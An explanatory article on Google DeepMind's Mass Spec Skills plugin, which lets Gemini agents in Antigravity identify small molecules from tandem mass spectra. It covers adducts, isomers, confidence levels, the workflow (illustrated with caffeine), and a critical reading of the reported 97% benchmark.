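# Mass Spec Skills: Google DeepMind's agent for identifying molecules from tandem mass spectra

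## What a tandem mass spectrum shows and why most spectra go unidentified

On 25 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Mass Spec Skills, a plugin that lets an agent (a language model that plans steps, runs tools and uses their results) identify small molecules from tandem mass spectrometry data. In *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity*, Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues (2026) describe it as pairing Gemini, Google's language model, with established mass spectrometry tools. In the company's test on 100 known compounds, the agent found the right structure in about 97% of attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026). Without the skills or internet access, the same models were right in under 4% of attempts.

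Tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS) selects one kind of charged molecule, breaks it apart and records the masses of the pieces. Chemists use it to find out which small molecules a sample of blood, soil or plant tissue contains, such as nutrients, hormones, drugs, pollutants and their breakdown products. A modern instrument can detect tens of thousands of molecular signals in one sample, according to *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release. But the instrument's output is a list of masses, and working out a molecule's structure from them is a separate and much harder task.

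### How the instrument makes a spectrum

Laboratories usually place a liquid chromatograph in front of the mass spectrometer. The chromatograph pumps the dissolved sample through a packed column, and different compounds leave the column at different times. *MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev et al., 2024), a benchmark for identification software, describes the steps each compound then goes through.

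The instrument first ionises the molecule, because electric fields can steer only charged particles. The common method, electrospray ionisation, turns the solution into a fine charged mist, from which the molecule emerges with an ion attached. The combination is called an adduct. The most familiar adduct is [M+H]+, the molecule plus a proton, but [M+Na]+, the molecule plus a sodium ion, is also common. A mass spectrometer measures m/z, which is mass divided by charge. Small molecules usually carry a single charge, so their m/z usually equals the mass of the ion.

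Next the instrument selects a precursor, the intact charged molecule to break, by letting through only ions in a narrow m/z window. In *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics*, Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues (2023) used a window 2.0 m/z wide in some of their own runs. If two compounds leave the column together and their ions both fall within the window, the instrument breaks both and records a chimeric spectrum, which contains fragments from each.

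The selected ions then collide with a neutral gas and break. The collision energy setting controls how hard they hit. As the energy rises, less of the precursor survives, and eventually even the larger fragments break. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, note that the setting changes the proportions of the fragments and sometimes determines whether a diagnostic fragment appears. *Creation of an Open-Access High-Resolution Tandem Mass Spectral Library*, a project on 1,000 food toxicants, ran its spectra through matching software one collision energy at a time. The software annotated 634 compounds correctly at a normalised energy of 30, and fewer at higher energies.

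The instrument records an m/z value and an intensity for each charged piece. The intensity measures how much of that piece reached the detector. Each pair of values is a fragment peak, and the list of peaks is the MS/MS spectrum. The instrument can't detect pieces that leave without a charge, called neutral losses, so chemists infer them from the gaps between peaks.

### Caffeine, worked through

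Caffeine has the formula C8H10N4O2, and its [M+H]+ ion has an m/z of 195.0877. When that ion breaks, it can lose methyl isocyanate (CH3NCO), and the remaining fragment can then lose carbon monoxide (CO):

195.0877 − 57.0215 = 138.0662

138.0662 − 27.9949 = 110.0713

A chemist works in the other direction, starting from the peaks at 195.0877, 138.0662 and 110.0713 and using the two differences between successive peaks to infer which groups broke off.

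Measured values never agree exactly with calculated ones, so every comparison needs a tolerance. The custom is to state it in parts per million (ppm):

error in ppm = (measured m/z − calculated m/z) ÷ calculated m/z × 1,000,000

At m/z 195.0877, a 5 ppm tolerance accepts values from about 195.0867 to 195.0887. This excludes ferulic acid (C10H10O4), a plant compound whose [M+H]+ ion also rounds to 195 but has an exact m/z of 195.0652, about 115 ppm away. The same precision distinguishes losses of similar mass. Carbon monoxide and nitrogen gas both have a mass of about 28, but a loss of N2 from 138.0662 would leave a peak at 110.0601, roughly 100 ppm from the one that caffeine gives.

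All of this arithmetic depends on identifying the adduct correctly. Caffeine with a sodium ion attached appears at m/z 217.0696. Someone who mistakes that peak for [M+H]+ will subtract a proton and search for a molecule of mass 216.0623, which is 22 units too heavy. The formula and the candidates (the structures proposed as possible identities) will then be for the wrong molecule, and Yu and colleagues warn that software may still return a confident-looking answer.

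### Different molecules with the same mass

Better mass accuracy narrows the choice of formula but can't distinguish isomers, which are different molecules with the same formula and so exactly the same mass. For example, theophylline (an asthma drug), theobromine (from cocoa) and paraxanthine (the main product when the human body breaks down caffeine) differ from caffeine only in lacking one methyl group, a different one in each. All three are C7H8N4O2, with an [M+H]+ ion at 181.0720.

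Fragmentation can distinguish theobromine from theophylline and paraxanthine, but those two share their main fragment. The piece that breaks off first contains the nitrogen atom at position 1 of the ring. Theophylline and paraxanthine both have a methyl group on that nitrogen, so both can lose methyl isocyanate and leave a fragment at m/z 124.0505. Theobromine has a hydrogen atom there instead, so it loses the lighter isocyanic acid (HNCO, 43.0058) and leaves a fragment at m/z 138.0662, the same m/z as caffeine's first fragment.

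Larger molecules generally have more possible isomers. *The critical role that spectral libraries play in capturing the metabolomics community knowledge* (Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, 2022) gives the example of hexenoylcarnitine, a compound from the body's fat metabolism. Its spectrum clearly shows its chemical family, but routine matching cannot distinguish between 14 possible isomers, which differ in the position of a double bond or in the arrangement of the atoms in space.

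Mirror-image molecules, or enantiomers, are the extreme case. They have the same atoms and bonds, with identical distances and angles, so each bond takes the same energy to break in either form. The collision gas has no handedness, so it breaks both forms into the same fragments in the same proportions. Even better software couldn't tell them apart from their peak lists.

Other measurements can supply what the fragments lack:

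- Retention time is how long a compound takes to pass through the chromatography column. It depends on how strongly the molecule sticks to the packing, which can differ between isomers with matching fragments.
- Ion mobility is the speed at which an ion drifts through a gas under an electric field. Compact ions drift faster than extended ones, so the measurement reflects shape.
- Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records signals that depend on the surroundings of individual atoms, and with them a chemist can work out which atom is attached to which.

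Telling enantiomers apart takes one more step in each case, because an ordinary column, drift gas or NMR solvent, like the collision gas, interacts the same way with both mirror-image forms. The chemist has to use something chiral, such as a column with a chiral packing.

NMR gives the most structural detail but has the most demanding sample requirements. Bittremieux and colleagues wanted to confirm a suspected new member of the apratoxins, a family of compounds from marine cyanobacteria. They began with 241.4 milligrams of extract and had 1.2 milligrams of semi-pure material after two rounds of separation. NMR then supported their interpretation of the fragments, because the signals of the amino acid proline had disappeared and signals consistent with a different amino acid had appeared. No laboratory can do this for thousands of spectra. Yu and colleagues instead advise keeping the rival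 structures under consideration and choosing the next measurement to test the exact point on which those structures differ.

### How many spectra get a name

Annotating a spectrum means assigning a compound or structure to it, and laboratories manage this for only a small minority of the spectra they record. 杨 repeats the figures that circulated with the release, which were about 5% of measured spectra on average and 10% for human samples. Bittremieux and colleagues gave the same figures in 2023, citing the 2022 review by Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein.

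The 2023 paper also measured the match rate directly, by comparing 521 million spectra from 1,335 public datasets with the open spectral libraries, which are collections of spectra recorded from known compounds. On average, 5.5% of the spectra in a dataset matched. The median was 3.6%, so a few well-covered datasets pull the average up. In 72 later datasets, the average was 5.7%.

Other estimates vary but are also low. The 2022 review reports that the share of spectra identified on GNPS, the public platform behind both studies, rose from 2% in 2014 to 13% in 2022. The 2023 paper used the June 2021 version of the reference libraries, which had more than doubled in size by September 2022. That growth probably explains much of the gap between the paper's 5.5% and the review's 13%. Bushuiev and colleagues put the usual share below 10%. *Functional metabolomics of the human scalp* annotated 2–4%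 of its signals by library matching, below the 10% usually given for human samples.

These are shares of spectra, and the share of molecules would be different. In 514 human brain samples, Bittremieux and colleagues obtained 248,317 matches but only 1,305 distinct annotations, or about 190 spectra for each. The rate also depends on the matching rule. The team required at least six shared peaks, so a molecule that breaks into only three or four pieces could not be matched even if it was in the library.

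Chemists call the unexplained remainder the "dark matter" of metabolomics, the study of all the small molecules in a sample. Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the phrase for spectra that nobody has assigned to a structure. Patti (2025), in *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes*, extends the idea to proteins and lipids and calls it "dark omics".

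Some unidentified spectra surely come from undiscovered substances, but much of the gap has more ordinary causes. 杨 reports that many of the unexplained signals come from molecules that are already listed in public structure databases but have no spectrum in any library. In other cases, the library has a spectrum of the compound, but from a different ion than the one in the sample. According to Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, two thirds of the positive-ion spectra in two large public libraries come from protonated molecules, whereas real samples also produce sodium adducts, clusters of several molecules and fragments that form before the instrument selects an ion.

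Noisy, irreproducible spectra are unlikely to be the main reason for the low annotation rate. In the 2023 paper, grouping near-identical spectra and discarding those that occurred only once removed some 353 million spectra, about two thirds of the total. Of the 8.5 million groups left, 5.3% had an annotation, almost the same rate as before the filtering.

### A scale for how sure an identification is

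Chemists need a way to report how certain an annotation is, because it can be anything from a plausible guess to a proof. The scale usually used in environmental work comes from *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, 2014). It runs from level 5, the weakest, to level 1, the strongest. The table applies it to a signal at m/z 181.0720 from a cocoa extract.

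| Level | Evidence | What a chemist could report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass and nothing else | An ion at m/z 181.0720 |
| 4 | One molecular formula fits the data | C7H8N4O2 |
| 3 | Candidate structures, with no decisive evidence for one | Theobromine, theophylline or paraxanthine |
| 2b | Diagnostic fragments or context favour one structure, without a library spectrum | Probably theobromine, from the loss of HNCO and the cocoa |
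| 2a | A clear match to a library spectrum | Probably theobromine, from the match |
| 1 | A pure reference standard gives the same retention time and the same spectrum | Theobromine, confirmed |

Laboratories apply these levels slightly differently. *Comprehensive HRMS Chemical Characterization of Pomegranate-Based Antioxidant Drinks* requires a similarity score above 0.7 for level 2a. It assigns level 3 to results from in-silico fragmentation, in which software calculates how a candidate could break apart and compares the pieces with the measured peaks. *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data* also requires that no other candidate conflict with a library match, and keeps unresolved positional isomers at level 3. Under that rule, a good match for paraxanthine would stay at level 3 until someone ruled out theophylline.

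The levels grade evidence, and a software score cannot replace them. Yu and colleagues point out that a similarity of 0.90 measures how alike two spectra are. It does not mean 90% certainty, because an isomer may score just as well. For this reason, forensic toxicologists must compare a suspected drug with reference material under the same conditions before a court can rely on the result.

Bittremieux and colleagues identified one compound by starting from a similar spectrum and then testing a purchased standard. Their spectrum resembled that of hexanoylcarnitine, but its precursor was 12.036 daltons lighter. They ruled out a missing carbon atom, which would account for 12.000 daltons. Losing C2H4 and gaining an oxygen atom fitted the difference, and together with the fragments this suggested 3-hydroxybutyrylcarnitine. They bought the 3R form of that compound and ran it, and its spectrum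 matched theirs with a score of 0.9988 out of 1. They did not run the 3S form, which has the other possible arrangement at the same carbon atom, so the comparison cannot exclude it.

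## How the Mass Spec Skills agent gets from a spectrum to a structure

Bittremieux and colleagues identified their carnitine compound by interpreting one spectrum by hand and then buying a standard. A single study can produce thousands of spectra, too many to handle this way, according to IT之家's *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Mass Spec Skills automates the routine that analytical chemists already follow. The chemists search a spectral library, work out the molecular formula, fetch candidates from a structure database and compare each one with the measured fragments. Google developed the skills with analytical chemists and built them on open-source tools from the mass spectrometry community. Brunck and colleagues present the skills as a way to interpret spectra "at scale".

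### Gemini, Antigravity and the skills

Gemini reads the chemist's request, picks the next step and interprets the results. Google DeepMind tested the skills with three versions of Gemini. EconoTimes lists them as the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash and the frontier models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

A language model only produces text, so Gemini relies on a program called Antigravity to run the commands it writes. Google's developer tutorial *Authoring Google Antigravity Skills* describes Antigravity as a platform for launching, monitoring and coordinating agents. Antigravity passes the output of each command back to Gemini, which uses it to write the next command. This continues until Gemini writes a final answer.

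A skill is a folder of material for one kind of task. It must contain a text file named SKILL.md, which starts with the skill's name and a description of when to use it. The rest of the file gives instructions, which can include the goal, the steps in order, worked examples and a list of things the agent must not do. The folder can also hold scripts, which are small programs the agent can run, and reference documents it can read.

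Gemini reads this material in stages. Google's tutorial warns that unused tools can take up 40,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), which makes the model slower, more expensive and easier to confuse. The skill format avoids this, as Google Cloud's *Agent skills* explains, by loading only names and descriptions at startup, about 100 tokens per skill. The agent reads a skill's full instructions once a request matches the description, and it opens reference documents or runs scripts only when the task requires them. A script's code can stay out of the model's working memory because the model needs only the output.

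A skill's description therefore has to be precise. For example, Tessl's *science-skills*, a catalogue of skills that Google DeepMind has published, includes a skill for AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures. Its description limits the skill to requests that contain a protein's database identifier and excludes those that give only the protein's name.

Two skills from K-Dense, unconnected with Google's, show what such a folder can contain for mass spectrometry. K-Dense's *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?* describes a skill that packages the open-source OpenMS software as a SKILL.md file, 16 scripts and 6 reference documents. The other skill, *Matchms*, covers a Python package for cleaning and comparing spectra. It is written for one release of the package and points to a guide on names that older tutorials use but the package has dropped. A model working from memory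 could easily use those names and write commands that no longer run.

Google's own scientific skills date from May 2026, when Kohli and Matias announced Science Skills in *Gemini for Science*. The bundle connects agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools. Google's *Gemini for Science* page lists PubChem and ChEMBL, which both hold small-molecule structures, among the databases that Antigravity agents can use.

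Later releases added skills for particular fields. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced skills on 3 November for searching compounds and proposing new ones in drug discovery. Mass Spec Skills followed three weeks later. On 1 December, *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) added skills for curating datasets and verifying citations.

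The researcher and the agent divided the work in much the same way throughout. IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026) describes a search for new antibiotics in which the researcher set the biological goal and strategy, while the agent searched databases, analysed structures and summarised the literature. But to look up a molecule in PubChem, an agent needs a search term such as a name, formula or structure. A peak list contains none of these, and Mass Spec Skills adds the steps that produce them.

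### The workflow, with caffeine as an illustration

The example below uses the caffeine spectrum to show what each step involves. It is not the log of a real run, and its measured values are invented. Each is within 3 ppm of the calculated value.

The chemist starts by describing the task in ordinary language and giving the instrument's tolerances. IT之家 reports that users don't have to configure the underlying tools. For caffeine, the chemist might supply a peak list with a precursor at m/z 195.0880, state that the instrument measured positive ions, and ask for an identification with tolerances of 5 ppm for the precursor and 10 ppm for the fragments. The chemist has to supply the tolerances because they depend on the instrument and its calibration, which a bare peak list doesn't describe.

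**Cleaning the spectrum** removes peaks that are probably noise from the raw peak list. Suppose the caffeine list includes very weak peaks at m/z 121.4127 and 212.1184. No plausible combination of atoms has the first mass. The second is heavier than the precursor, and a singly charged ion cannot break into a piece heavier than itself. A cleaning script would remove both and keep 195.0880, 138.0659, 110.0715 and 83.0606.

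Cleaning can also remove useful peaks. A common rule discards every peak below a set percentage of the tallest one, but the peak that distinguishes two isomers may be among the weakest in the spectrum. Too high a threshold removes it before the comparison begins.

**Searching a spectral library.** The agent compares the cleaned spectrum with recorded spectra of known compounds and gets a ranked list of compounds, each scored by how closely its peaks match. EconoTimes reports that the test spectra came from a collection hosted by MoNA (MassBank of North America), a public repository, but the agent doesn't necessarily search that collection.

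This step would normally identify caffeine, because the large libraries all contain its spectrum. The remaining steps matter most for molecules with no usable library spectrum, so suppose from here on that caffeine's is missing.

**Working out the formula.** The input is now the precursor's m/z, the adduct and the tolerance. If the adduct is [M+H]+, subtracting the mass of a proton gives the mass of the neutral molecule:

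195.0880 − 1.0073 = 194.0807

A script can then list every combination of atoms with that mass. If the molecule contains only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, two formulas lie within 10 ppm. C8H10N4O2 is about 2 ppm away, and C7H14O6, the formula of the sugar derivative methyl glucoside, is almost 9 ppm away. The chemist's 5 ppm tolerance excludes C7H14O6.

That choice can be checked against the fragments. A fragment can contain only atoms that were in the precursor, and no combination of atoms from protonated C7H14O6 has a mass close to the peak at 138.0659. C6H8N3O+ is about 2 ppm from the peak, and protonated C8H10N4O2 contains all of its atoms. This step produces a short list of formulas, which here has only one entry.

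**Fetching candidates.** The agent searches public chemical databases for known structures with that formula. According to IT之家, the search covers millions of compounds. PubChem is probably one of these databases, since Google already offers it to Antigravity agents and checked that every test compound had a PubChem entry.

A search for C8H10N4O2 would return caffeine and many of its isomers. One is enprofylline, an asthma drug with a propyl group in place of one of caffeine's methyl groups and hydrogen atoms in place of the other two. Another is isocaffeine, which differs from caffeine only in having a methyl group on nitrogen 9 of the ring system instead of nitrogen 7.

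Software uses in-silico fragmentation to calculate the pieces each candidate could break into, then looks for those pieces among the measured peaks. It ranks the candidates and lists the peaks that match each one's calculated fragments.

Enprofylline should match the spectrum poorly. It has a hydrogen atom on nitrogen 1, where caffeine has a methyl group, so it would lose isocyanic acid instead of methyl isocyanate and leave a fragment at m/z 152.0818, where the spectrum has no peak. Caffeine and isocaffeine both account for all four measured peaks, because both have a methyl group on nitrogen 1 and can lose methyl isocyanate, so comparing masses alone can't distinguish them.

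**Writing the report.** The agent gathers the results into a report that the chemist can audit, with a proposed structure and the chain of evidence behind it. For caffeine, the annotated peaks might look like this:

| Measured m/z | Ion formula | Explanation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195.0880 | C8H11N4O2+ | Intact molecule plus a proton | +1.8 ppm |
| 138.0659 | C6H8N3O+ | Loss of methyl isocyanate (CH3NCO) | −2.1 ppm |
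| 110.0715 | C5H8N3+ | Further loss of carbon monoxide (CO) | +2.1 ppm |
| 83.0606 | C4H7N2+ | Further loss of hydrogen cyanide (HCN) | +2.7 ppm |

A chemist can recalculate each row of such a table in a minute or two. Checking the conclusion also requires the assumed adduct, the peaks removed during cleaning and the closest alternative candidates. In this example, the table supports isocaffeine as well as caffeine, so a report that named only caffeine would overstate the evidence. The result would be level 3 on the scale of Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues.

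Chemists can also use each stage separately. IT之家 gives noise removal, peak annotation and isomer comparison as examples. Someone who already suspects one of two drugs could ask only for the comparison and skip the database search.

### What the scripts calculate and what the model decides

The workflow depends on exact mass calculations, large database searches and simulated bond breaking, and IT之家 reports that a language model cannot do these reliably alone. A language model generates likely text, and a plausible mass can be wrong in the third decimal place. At m/z 195, an error of 0.002 is about 10 ppm, enough to exclude the right formula under a 5 ppm tolerance.

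Google's tutorial includes a skill that checks whether a database design follows a company's rules. The agent must run a script rather than look for errors by reading the file, because the rules are easy to miss when reading. The script returns either a pass or a list of errors, and the agent explains the result to the user. A mass spectrometry skill can handle arithmetic the same way, with a script that calculates the neutral mass and lists the formulas for Gemini to work from.

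Google Cloud calls the output of such scripts deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. A chemist who doubts the formula list for caffeine can run the script again with the same settings, which will either reproduce the list or expose a mistake. Searches of a live database are a partial exception because its contents change. A search for C8H10N4O2 next year could return more structures than it does now.

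Gemini chooses the steps and settings. Its first important decision comes after the library search. If the best match has a high score, the agent can report it or go on to test it against the calculated fragments. If the score is low, the agent has to decide whether the compound is missing from the library or something is wrong with the spectrum, for example because a second compound passed through the same selection window.

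An adduct error can produce conflicting evidence. If the request labels caffeine's sodium adduct as [M+H]+, the formula script will return only wrong formulas, even though its arithmetic is correct. The database may then return real molecules with those formulas, and one may explain a few peaks by chance.

A good chemist would notice that the candidates fit badly and would look for other signs of sodium, such as a signal at 195.0877 with the same retention time. The chemist would then subtract the mass of a sodium ion instead of a proton, which would lead the search back to caffeine. The agent has to make the same connection. A script will do so only if someone has written it to check for that mistake or to try several adducts by default.

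When to stop is also partly a matter of judgement. If the model stopped at the first candidate that explained all four peaks, it would report caffeine or isocaffeine, whichever came first in the list. Searching further would reveal the tie but take more computing time. A skill's instructions can leave less to the model's judgement. Google Cloud recommends fixed checkpoints and explicit conditions for finishing, and a skill for this task could require the agent to report every candidate whose score is close to the best.

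Rerunning a script can expose a wrong calculation, but it may not reveal a wrong judgement, because every figure in the report can be correct even if the agent has overlooked a better explanation. A record of the agent's actions helps reviewers check its judgement. Google Cloud's agent platform logs each use of a skill as a separate event, so a reviewer can see whether the agent ever tried a sodium adduct.

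### Molecules that no database lists

The agent can identify a molecule that has no library spectrum if a structure database lists it. If the molecule is in neither the library nor the database, the correct structure won't be among the candidates in the last two steps. IT之家 reports that the agent then returns a predicted formula, peak labels and a detailed annotation table, and can point out parts of the structure that the fragments support. EconoTimes describes the results as candidates for a chemist to assess, not as confirmation of a new molecule.

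If nobody had ever described caffeine, the agent could still report the formula C8H10N4O2 and the four annotated peaks. The loss of methyl isocyanate would suggest a methyl group on a nitrogen atom next to a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). The loss of carbon monoxide would suggest a second carbonyl group, and the loss of hydrogen cyanide is common in rings that contain nitrogen. Together these losses account for four of the eight carbon atoms, two of the four nitrogen atoms and both oxygen atoms.

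The rest of the molecule would be in the fragment at 83.0606, which has the formula C4H7N2+. How those atoms are connected, and how the lost pieces were attached to them, can't be determined from the peak. The identification is therefore at level 4 on the Schymanski scale, a formula without a structure, although the suggested fragments narrow the possibilities. A chemist could use those fragments to look for related known compounds or to decide whether to purify the sample for NMR.

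An incomplete database is more likely to mislead a chemist when it contains a close isomer of the missing molecule. Suppose PubChem listed isocaffeine but not caffeine. The agent would retrieve isocaffeine, find an explanation for all four peaks, and write a report that looked as well supported as a correct one. If the search had returned no candidates, the chemist would know that the molecule might be new. The agent can detect that the right molecule is missing only if the available candidates explain the spectrum poorly.

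This matters most in natural-product research, where chemists search plants and microbes for compounds that nobody has described. New compounds there often resemble known ones, as the apratoxins do. EconoTimes expects drug-discovery teams in this field to benefit from faster identification. The clearest benefit is probably that chemists can recognise known compounds quickly and spend their time on the rest.

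Even with a complete database, the agent could not resolve some structures. IT之家 reports that, like other methods that rely on these spectra, it needs additional measurements to distinguish mirror-image molecules and some closely related isomers. For the tie between caffeine and isocaffeine, the simplest test would probably be to run standards of both and compare their retention times with the sample's.

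### Access and licence

To use Mass Spec Skills, users download the Antigravity application and install the Mass Spec plugin. Companies can sign in to an enterprise account with Google Cloud credentials. Google is also offering 10,000 scientists six months of free access to Antigravity's highest usage tier. IT之家 reports that applications are open and that Google is checking each applicant's eligibility and granting access gradually.

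It is less clear whether Google has published the code. The company keeps its earlier scientific skills in a public repository, Google DeepMind's *science-skills*. The software there is under the Apache License 2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Other material is under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which requires users to credit the source. Some of the outside databases have their own terms, which users are responsible for following.

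That description covers genomics, structural biology and literature search but does not mention mass spectrometry. Mass Spec Skills is built on open-source tools, but that doesn't mean its own code is open, because permissive licences let a company build on open code without publishing its additions. Until Google names a repository and a licence for the new skills, we can be sure only that the Apache terms apply to the earlier ones.

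Users of the plugin may be able to inspect its instructions anyway. Antigravity stores the files of the earlier Science plugin in an installation folder, and probably does the same for the Mass Spec plugin. Google DeepMind advises against editing files in that folder, because updates overwrite them, and recommends keeping modified or new skills in a personal folder. A laboratory that accepts library matches only above a similarity of 0.7, for example, could put that rule in its own skill. It would also need to record which version of the plugin produced each identification, since an update could change the instructions between batches of samples.

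Google Cloud warns that skills can contain hidden instructions or tampered scripts. It recommends scanning them before use and running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. Skills from unknown publishers are riskier than Google's own plugin, but any laboratory that adds third-party skills to the same agent faces this risk.

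## Google DeepMind's test on 100 known compounds

Google DeepMind tested the skills on 100 spectra of compounds of known structure, so it could mark each answer right or wrong. According to EconoTimes, the company took the spectra from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection, which MoNA hosts. It left out spectra with too few useful fragments and confirmed that PubChem had an entry for every structure. Three versions of Gemini then tried to identify the compounds under three conditions: with neither internet access nor the skills, with internet access only, and with both.

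### What the Enamine collection contains

The chemical supplier Enamine lists more than 16.1 billion molecules in its *REAL Database* that it expects to be able to make to order. Almost all of them exist only as computer records. Someone must have synthesised the compounds in the MoNA collection, however, because measuring a spectrum requires a real sample.

All the molecules in the database meet limits that medicinal chemists use to judge whether a compound could work as an oral drug. Each has a molecular mass of at most 500 and no more than five hydrogen-bond donors, ten hydrogen-bond acceptors and ten freely rotating bonds. The limits also cover how oily and how polar a molecule can be. Enamine also offers a larger set called REAL Space, so some compounds in the MoNA collection may fall outside these limits.

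Many natural molecules do not fit this profile. Apratoxin A, from the cyanobacterial family described earlier, has a mass of about 840. Palmitic acid, one of the most common fatty acids in the human body, has 14 rotatable bonds. Because the test covers synthetic, drug-like compounds, its score may not apply to lipids or large natural products.

Reports on the release do not name the laboratory that recorded the collection or the instruments it used. Neither can be inferred from the host, MoNA, because it accepts spectra from outside contributors. Neumann et al. (2025) explain that MoNA is an independent resource run by the Fiehn Lab in the United States. *Comparative Analysis of Formula and Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (2026) describes MoNA's spectra as coming from various laboratories with different protocols and instruments. *MSnLib Mass spectral libraries (.mgf and .json)*,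 another open resource, drew on a set of 10,240 Enamine compounds, but that set is a separate product from REAL.

The difficulty of the task depends on the instrument and the adducts. An instrument that measures mass to within a few ppm leaves a short list of possible formulas, far fewer than a less precise one would. In the positive-ion MoNA data that *Comparative Analysis* used, 78.6% of the spectra came from [M+H]+ ions. If the test set had a similar mix, the agent would seldom have encountered an unusual adduct.

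### How Google ran and scored the attempts

The test included three attempts at each spectrum. If every model made three attempts under every condition, there were 2,700 runs in total, or 300 for each combination of model and condition.

Google scored the answers by exact match, so an isomer of the right molecule got no credit. If the spectrum had been caffeine's, isocaffeine would have scored zero, the same as aspirin. This rule is sensible because a chemist who orders the wrong isomer as a reference standard has wasted the money.

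It is unclear how the rule treated molecules that differ only in the arrangement of their atoms in space. MS/MS can't distinguish mirror-image forms, so an agent could work out every bond correctly and still choose the wrong form. A scorer can avoid this by comparing only which atoms are bonded to which.

A run that lasted more than an hour counted as a failure. That limit makes sense for a tool meant to process thousands of spectra, but it means the score doesn't separate slow runs from wrong answers. Google excluded runs that failed because of temporary infrastructure or quota errors. Such errors aren't mistakes in chemistry, but long, difficult runs may be more likely to hit a quota, so excluding them could raise the score. The reports don't give the number of excluded runs. If Google had excluded 10 of 300 runs and all 10 would otherwise have failed, counting them would lower a score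 of 97% to about 94%.

The company describes the result as accuracy in identifying and verifying molecules. "Verifying" here means the agent checked a proposed structure against the data and chemical databases. For example, it recalculated the structure's exact mass and formula, according to NetEase's *97%的识别准确率，DeepMind让AI从质谱碎片中识别未知分子* (2026), a Chinese report on the release.

None of the agent's answers could reach level 1 on the scale of Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, because that level requires measuring a reference standard and the agent made no measurements. An answer based on a clear library match would be at level 2a. An answer based only on calculated fragments would usually be at level 3, or at level 2b if the fragments fit one structure clearly better than the others.

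Google could mark the agent's answers because the collection records which compound produced each spectrum, but a chemist with an unknown sample has no such record. A high score on this test gives the chemist reason to trust the agent's suggestions more, but the chemist still needs a reference standard to confirm each one.

### Results for the three models

EconoTimes gives the internet-only results as error rates. The table converts them to accuracy.

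| Model | No internet, no skills | Internet only | Internet and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 4% | under 25% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |

All three models almost always failed when given only a peak list, partly because of the compounds tested. A language model's training data probably contains a lot about caffeine, including its main fragments, but little or nothing about most of the molecules that Enamine sells.

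Internet access raised Argon's and Carbon's accuracy by somewhere between 63 and 75 percentage points, and the skills then added another 22 to 30, so roughly 70 to 75% of their total improvement came with internet access. For Flash, internet access added less than 25 points and the skills more than 72, so about three quarters or more of its improvement came with the skills.

The skills still helped the larger models, Argon and Carbon, a good deal. These models failed on 25 to 33 of every 100 attempts with internet access alone, and on about 3 with the skills. Flash with the skills also did better than either larger model with internet access alone.

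NetEase reports that the models with only internet access often made mistakes when searching for spectra and processing the data. A skill can prevent these mistakes by supplying a tested script. The larger models could apparently work out much of the procedure themselves, but Flash usually couldn't.

These shares depend on the order in which Google added the two resources. Google did not test a fourth condition, the skills without internet access, so nobody can tell how much the skills would contribute on their own. Some of the agent's tools, such as the script that lists possible formulas, could in principle run offline, but a live database search could not.

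The reports also describe the failures in the internet-only runs slightly differently. EconoTimes writes that the models were wrong on a share of attempts, while IT之家 writes that they missed a share of the spectra. Neither outlet separates wrong structures from runs that ended without an answer. The distinction matters because a wrong structure may end up in a publication, while a missing answer only delays a laboratory's work.

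For most chemists, Flash's result is the useful one. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google at first gave only selected cybersecurity defenders access to Carbon. It also reports that Carbon is substantially better than Argon at coding but hallucinates more often on a test of factual knowledge. With the skills, neither difference visibly affected accuracy.

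### Savings in tokens

The skills also reduced how much text the models generated. EconoTimes reports that with the skills, Flash used slightly more than a quarter as many tokens per attempt, Argon half as many and Carbon a little over four-fifths as many. The comparison is with the internet-only runs, according to NetEase.

A model that fails often also has to generate more text for each correct answer. Suppose Flash used 100 units of text per attempt with internet access alone. At an accuracy of 25%, which is more than it achieved, each correct answer would cost 400 units:

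100 ÷ 0.25 = 400

With the skills, an attempt would use about 26 units, and almost every attempt would succeed:

26 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 27

That is about one-fifteenth as much text per correct answer. By the same measure, the reduction was a little under threefold for Argon and a little under twofold for Carbon.

These ratios cover only the tokens that a model writes, so they aren't cost ratios. Users also pay for the tokens it reads, and the skills add instructions and tool output to those. The news reports give only relative figures, so a laboratory can't work out the cost per spectrum from them.

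### How precise the 97% figure is

A sample of 100 compounds can give a somewhat high or low score by chance. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest formula gives 97% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, but its upper end is above 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

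[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of independent trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the interval is about 92% to 99%.

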